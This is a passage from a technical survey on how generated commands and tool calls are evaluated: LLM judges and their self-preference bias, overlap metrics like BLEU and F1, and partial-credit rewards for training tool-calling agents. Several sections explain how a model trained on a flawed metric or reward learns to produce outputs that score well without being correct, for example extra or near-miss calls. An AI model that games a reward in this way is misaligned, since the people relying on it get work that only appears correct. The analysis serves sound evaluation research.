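Judges of whole agent runs can also miss changes that don't appear on the screen. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs of agents that operate phone apps. The best judge for each of five sets of tasks was right 88% to 95% of the time. Some judges rejected successful runs because they relied on the last screenshot, or because the agent had deleted a database entry or changed a setting with no visible sign. A state check would detect those changes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) combines the two methods by giving its judge a list of database changes.

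Some developers also use a judge's ratings to train agents. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 81% to 89% of 100 runs, depending on which quality it rated. These were "gold" runs, and if most of them were good, a judge that approved nearly everything would also have agreed with most of the labels. False accepts matter more in training than in a one-off test because the agent is rewarded for them and can learn to produce more.

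### Bias towards a model's own outputs

A judge may rate answers from its own model family more highly. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests that a familiar style can cause this in code, and that long comments can make a program look more rigorous than it is. When a judge chooses between two answers, their order can also affect the choice. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) attributes much of the judges' error to this order effect.

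If a judge model scores its own answers higher than another model's, that doesn't prove bias, because its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent measure of quality from the judge's score. For commands, running them can provide that measure. Suppose 70% of the judge's own commands work in tests but it accepts 80%, while 75% of another model's commands work and it accepts 75%. The judge then overrates its own commands by ten percentage points and doesn't overrate the other model's.

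By this standard, CodeSift's evidence is weak. Aggarwal and colleagues say their judges showed no bias, because a Mistral judge was more accurate than the others on code from the same Mistral model. That was true for one set of Python problems, but on another the Mistral judge was the least accurate of the three. Accuracy on its own code also doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient there than on other models' code.

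The Cypher study also leaves open whether the judge model overrated its own queries. GPT-4o-mini judged its own queries along with those of five other models, and rated 85.4% of its own results at least partly correct, the second-lowest figure of the six. The true figure could still be lower, and the 122 human labels can't be used to check this because they cover only Gemini Pro and DeepSeek.

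## When overlap scores are still useful, and how to test a metric before trusting it

A program can calculate BLEU or F1 for thousands of commands in seconds, without a sandbox or a model judge. This makes the scores useful for some jobs, as long as nobody reads them as the share of commands that work.

### Jobs for a cheap score

Sometimes nobody can run the output, as when a developer has records of calls to a bank's payment system but no test copy of it. Rudd and colleagues suggest that something like BLEU could serve as a first-order metric for generated code and queries, but they warn that it can't assess whether the code works. For tool calls, a structural match is usually better, since it uses the same references and needs only a parser. BLEU makes more sense for a language without a good parser.

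Overlap scores can also reveal formatting faults. Westenfelder and colleagues told models to write a bare command, but the models often wrapped it in Markdown code formatting. With a different prompt and a program that removed the wrapping, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%. If the wrapping adds one token at each end of a perfect seven-token command, the precisions fall to 7/9, 6/8, 5/7 and 4/6, and BLEU falls from 1 to 0.73. When a model's average BLEU suddenly drops like that, a developer can probably find the cause by reading a few outputs.

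Comparing text can also save work after an update. The developer compares each new command with the one the previous version wrote for the same request, if that earlier command passed its tests. If the two are identical, there is little reason to run the new one, so the developer only needs to run the changed commands in the sandbox.

Ranganath and Raghavendra use text overlap only for debugging in PIPE-Cypher. When they tested Qwen3.5-9B on 296 questions, 96% of its queries parsed but only 19% returned the right answer. More than half of the 240 failures ran normally but returned the wrong answer. Overlap could help a developer decide which of these to read first. A failed query with high overlap is probably a near miss, perhaps with one wrong value. A query that passed with low overlap may be a correct alternative worth adding to the references, or it may have passed by coincidence.

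Partial credit matters most when models fail nearly every question. Without worked examples in the prompt, eight of the eleven models in the same study got no questions right, so execution accuracy can't distinguish between them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 0.7% right. With examples that excluded close copies of the test questions, it got 67% right, while those eight stayed at zero. An overlap score might have shown in advance whether the queries it wrote without examples were close to correct.

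### One output, a ranking or a reward

A metric has to be most reliable when it is used to accept or reject a single output, because one wrongly accepted command can delete a folder. A researcher needs to know what share of correct outputs the metric accepts and what share of incorrect ones. The test has to include incorrect outputs that closely resemble correct ones.

To rank systems, the researcher also has to compare these rates between them, because errors cancel out only if they affect every system about equally.

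A model trained to maximize a metric learns to write whatever scores well, which changes the outputs being scored. A rising score during training is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Testing the trained model with another measure gives better evidence.

### How a metric can reverse a ranking

Let *a* be the share of a system's outputs that are right. Let *r* be the share of those right outputs that the metric accepts, and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The share of all outputs that the metric accepts is then:

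accepted = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Here are two hypothetical systems:

| System | *a* | *r* | *f* | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.242 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.364 |

System A gets far more requests right, but B gets the higher score. Precision doesn't reveal this error, because about 99% of the outputs the metric accepts from either system are right. If *r* were 0.30 for both systems, B would score 0.184 and the ranking would be correct. B overtakes A once B's *r* passes about 0.40.

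The value of *r* depends on how closely a system's style matches that of the references. For example, developers may have trained B on the corpus that supplied the references, so B writes `-delete` where the reference does, while A usually writes `-exec rm`. A similar mismatch in style probably lowered Codex's scores relative to TranX's in the study by Evtikhiev and colleagues.

Differences in *f* can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the metric accepts half of the right outputs from each of two systems. The first system is right 80% of the time and makes obvious mistakes, so *f* is 0.05 and it scores 0.41. The second is right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are near misses, so *f* is 0.5 and it scores 0.50.

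The formula also works for average scores without a cut-off, with *r* and *f* as the average scores of right and wrong outputs. Of the five commands for deleting old files, the two correct ones average 0.23 BLEU and the three wrong ones average 0.54. On a test set full of outputs like these, a system that got more requests right would have a lower average BLEU.

Someone who has measured *r* and *f* can work backwards to the true accuracy:

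*a* = (accepted − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For system A this gives 0.232/0.29, or 80%. But the result depends heavily on *r*. If the researcher had estimated *r* as 0.35 instead of 0.30, A's accuracy would come out as 68%. Using A's value of *r* for system B gives an accuracy of 122%, so *r* needs to be measured separately for each system.

### BLEU as a training reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. It first tested how often BLEU scored the answer people preferred higher, in about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by strong models, BLEU matched people's choices 74.2% of the time. A large reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, matched them about 76% to 78% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched them 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU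 matched them only 60.9% of the time.

The training method was GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each request and a program scores them. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely. With BLEU as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. Using a reward model gave 45.9, and random rewards gave 35.3.

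Chang and colleagues measured this success without BLEU. A model judge scored the benchmarks, and two people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both had co-written the paper, and they agreed only moderately, but a second kind of test, which measured factual accuracy, also favoured the BLEU-trained model.

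This is good evidence that BLEU can train a model to write better prose, but it may not apply to commands. Most of the training requests were writing tasks. One odd word has little effect on the score of an answer with hundreds of tokens, or on a reader's opinion of it, but it matters much more in a seven-token command. BLEU came relatively close to the reward models on requests about code, but the comparison used people's preferences between chatbot answers rather than tests of the code. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, probably because the same expression can be written in many ways, and so can a command.

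The five deletion commands show what could go wrong. For each answer, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, and the result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If a model wrote these five commands and BLEU scored them, the results would be:

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-7` instead of `+7` | no | 0.64 | +1.04 |
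| `-delete` moved to the front | no | 0.51 | +0.42 |
| no age condition | no | 0.47 | +0.25 |
| `-exec rm -f {} +` instead of `-delete` | yes | 0.46 | +0.20 |
| the two conditions swapped | yes | 0 | −1.91 |

This step would encourage all three wrong commands and strongly discourage a correct one. If the model had also written an exact copy of the reference, that copy would get +1.65, but `-7` would still get +0.44.

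Overlap may work better for training than for grading, because an exact copy of the reference always gets the highest reward and is correct if the reference is. A false reject does less harm in training if the model can learn to write the reference's version instead. In grading, it lowers the score of a system that works.

### Rewards for matching tool calls

Researchers can also train models on tool calls without running any tools. *Tool-R0* includes F1 over parameter names in its reward. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes matching names and arguments as the conventional setup, but this setup requires a reference call for every step.

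*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for each component of a tool call. For a single call with *k* parameters, a perfect match earns one point for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and *k* for the values. *ToolRL* rescales the total to run from −3 to 3 and adds a separate point for correct formatting.

In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) object that this can reward a call to the wrong tool if its arguments match. Their reward is zero unless the tool's name is correct. A correct name earns 0.4, the correct set of parameter names adds 0.3, and a full set of correct values adds the last 0.3.

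Here are the rewards for the bank transfer, excluding points for formatting. The last row assumes a different tool with the same parameters, such as one that schedules a transfer for later.

| Candidate | ToolRL | MATCH | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct transfer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 euros instead of 500 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| accounts swapped | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| right arguments, wrong tool | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

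Neither partial-credit formula penalises a model for making the correct transfer three times. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) warns that a reward based only on recall encourages extra calls, and deducts points for them. *Tool-R0* does the same.

Partial credit helps because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same request. Suppose a model gets a call completely right 5% of the time and writes four answers to each request, as in ToolRL. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.95⁴, or 81%. With an all-or-nothing reward, all four then get zero, so the model learns nothing from about four fifths of the requests. *STAR* (2026) notes that such a reward also gives zero to working calls that leave out an optional argument or differ slightly in format.

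Qian and colleagues tested their models partly on the executed calls in an earlier version of Berkeley's benchmark. After training, Qwen2.5-3B's score on these calls rose from 41% to 79%. Its accuracy on questions it answered with a web search tool, graded only on the final answer, rose from 52% to 60%. Its score on multi-turn tasks rose only from 1% to 4%.

Replacing partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward lowered the score on executed calls for all three models in that comparison. Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 75% to 61%, but Qwen2.5-3B lost less than one point and did slightly better on multi-turn tasks. On API-Bank, Liu and colleagues' model got 72% right with their own reward, and 65% with either ToolRL's reward or an all-or-nothing one.

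A higher reward in training didn't always mean a better model. When Qian and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate example answers, it earned higher rewards in the next stage than a version that skipped this step. But it scored 46% on Berkeley's benchmark, compared with 53% for the other version.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used the same matching program for the GRPO reward and the final test. Training on the xLAM dataset raised Qwen3-0.6B's exact matches on held-out xLAM requests from 66% to 79%. But some of the earlier mismatches may have been working calls that the model now writes in the dataset's style, so the increase in working calls could be smaller than 13 points.

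*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee et al., 2026) tests the parts of a matching reward against real success. The researchers trained agents on the airline tasks from τ-bench, which judge success with a state check. Their first reward gave full credit for calls that matched the reference and a little credit for others, including read-only lookups. Across 5,952 runs, matching calls were much more common in successful runs than in failed ones, while these lookups were equally common in both. So the researchers stopped rewarding the lookups and started penalising database changes that weren't in the reference.

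The first reward had lowered a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate from 58% to 54%. Rewarding only the final database state raised it to 68%, and the revised reward raised it to 69.5%. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the gap between 54% and 68% to different learning rates rather than the reward's design. Each figure comes from just 200 conversations, which is too few to show that the revised reward beats the final-state reward.

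### How to test a metric

A researcher can test any metric on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The experiment by Westenfelder and colleagues is a good model, apart from its use of mostly unrelated commands as the wrong ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect right outputs that differ in wording from the references, including some from every system in the comparison.
2. Collect near misses, both real mistakes and references with one flag, value or position changed.
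3. Label each output by running it in several environments, or ask experts who can't see the metric's score.
4. Split the requests into two groups and use the first to choose the metric's cut-off.
5. On the second group, measure *r* and *f* for each system.

Labels need as much care as the metric. A test that never makes the copy fail, for example by filling the backup disk, would label `cp -r data backup ; rm -r data` as right, even though the command deletes the data when the copy fails.

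The split in step 4 has to be by request. If versions of the same command are in both groups, the cut-off can look more reliable than it is.

Rudd and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples needed to estimate a rate:

*n* = *z*² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *ε*²

Here *m* is the expected rate, *ε* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If *r* is about 0.8, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 246 right outputs from each system. If *f* is about 0.5, the same margin takes about 384 wrong outputs, and a system that is right 80% of the time would have to answer about 1,920 requests to produce them.

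Near misses written by hand take less effort to produce, but the researcher should report results on them separately because the system may make different mistakes. Even if a metric accepts none of 300 near misses, its actual false-accept rate could still be about 1%.

### A trial on nine outputs

The five deletion commands can serve as the first group. For BLEU, a cut-off of 0.65 gives the most correct decisions on them, because it rejects all five. For token F1, the best cut-off is between 0.86 and 1, such as 0.9. That cut-off accepts the correct command with its conditions swapped, but it also accepts the command that deletes everything.

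The second group has four right outputs and five wrong ones for other requests. For the transfers, each name and each value counts as one token.

| Candidate | Right? | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find /workspace -amin +60 -type f`, with the conditions swapped | yes | 0 | 1 |
| `ls -R /dirpath/` instead of `tree /dirpath/` | yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| `du -d 0 -h` instead of `du -s .` | yes | 0 | 0.29 |
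| transfer with its labelled arguments in reverse order | yes | 0 | 1 |
| `-amin -60` instead of `-amin +60` | no | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| `-delete` instead of `-print` for old files | no | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| removal of empty folders, then of `/dev/null` | no | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| transfer of 5,000 euros instead of 500 | no | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| transfer with the accounts swapped | no | 0 | 1 |

BLEU accepts none of the four right outputs and three of the five wrong ones, so *r* is 0 and *f* is 0.6. The cut-off had produced no false accepts on the first group, which shows why the final measurement needs separate data. Token F1 does better, with an *r* of 0.5 and an *f* of 0.2, but the one wrong output it accepts sends money in the wrong direction.

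These nine outputs can't show how often either metric fails in practice, because each is an example of something overlap scores handle badly and none is an exact copy of its reference, which would usually pass under both metrics. A real test would use the systems' own outputs, and the researcher would have to repeat it with new outputs after a model update or a round of training, because either can change *r* and *f*.
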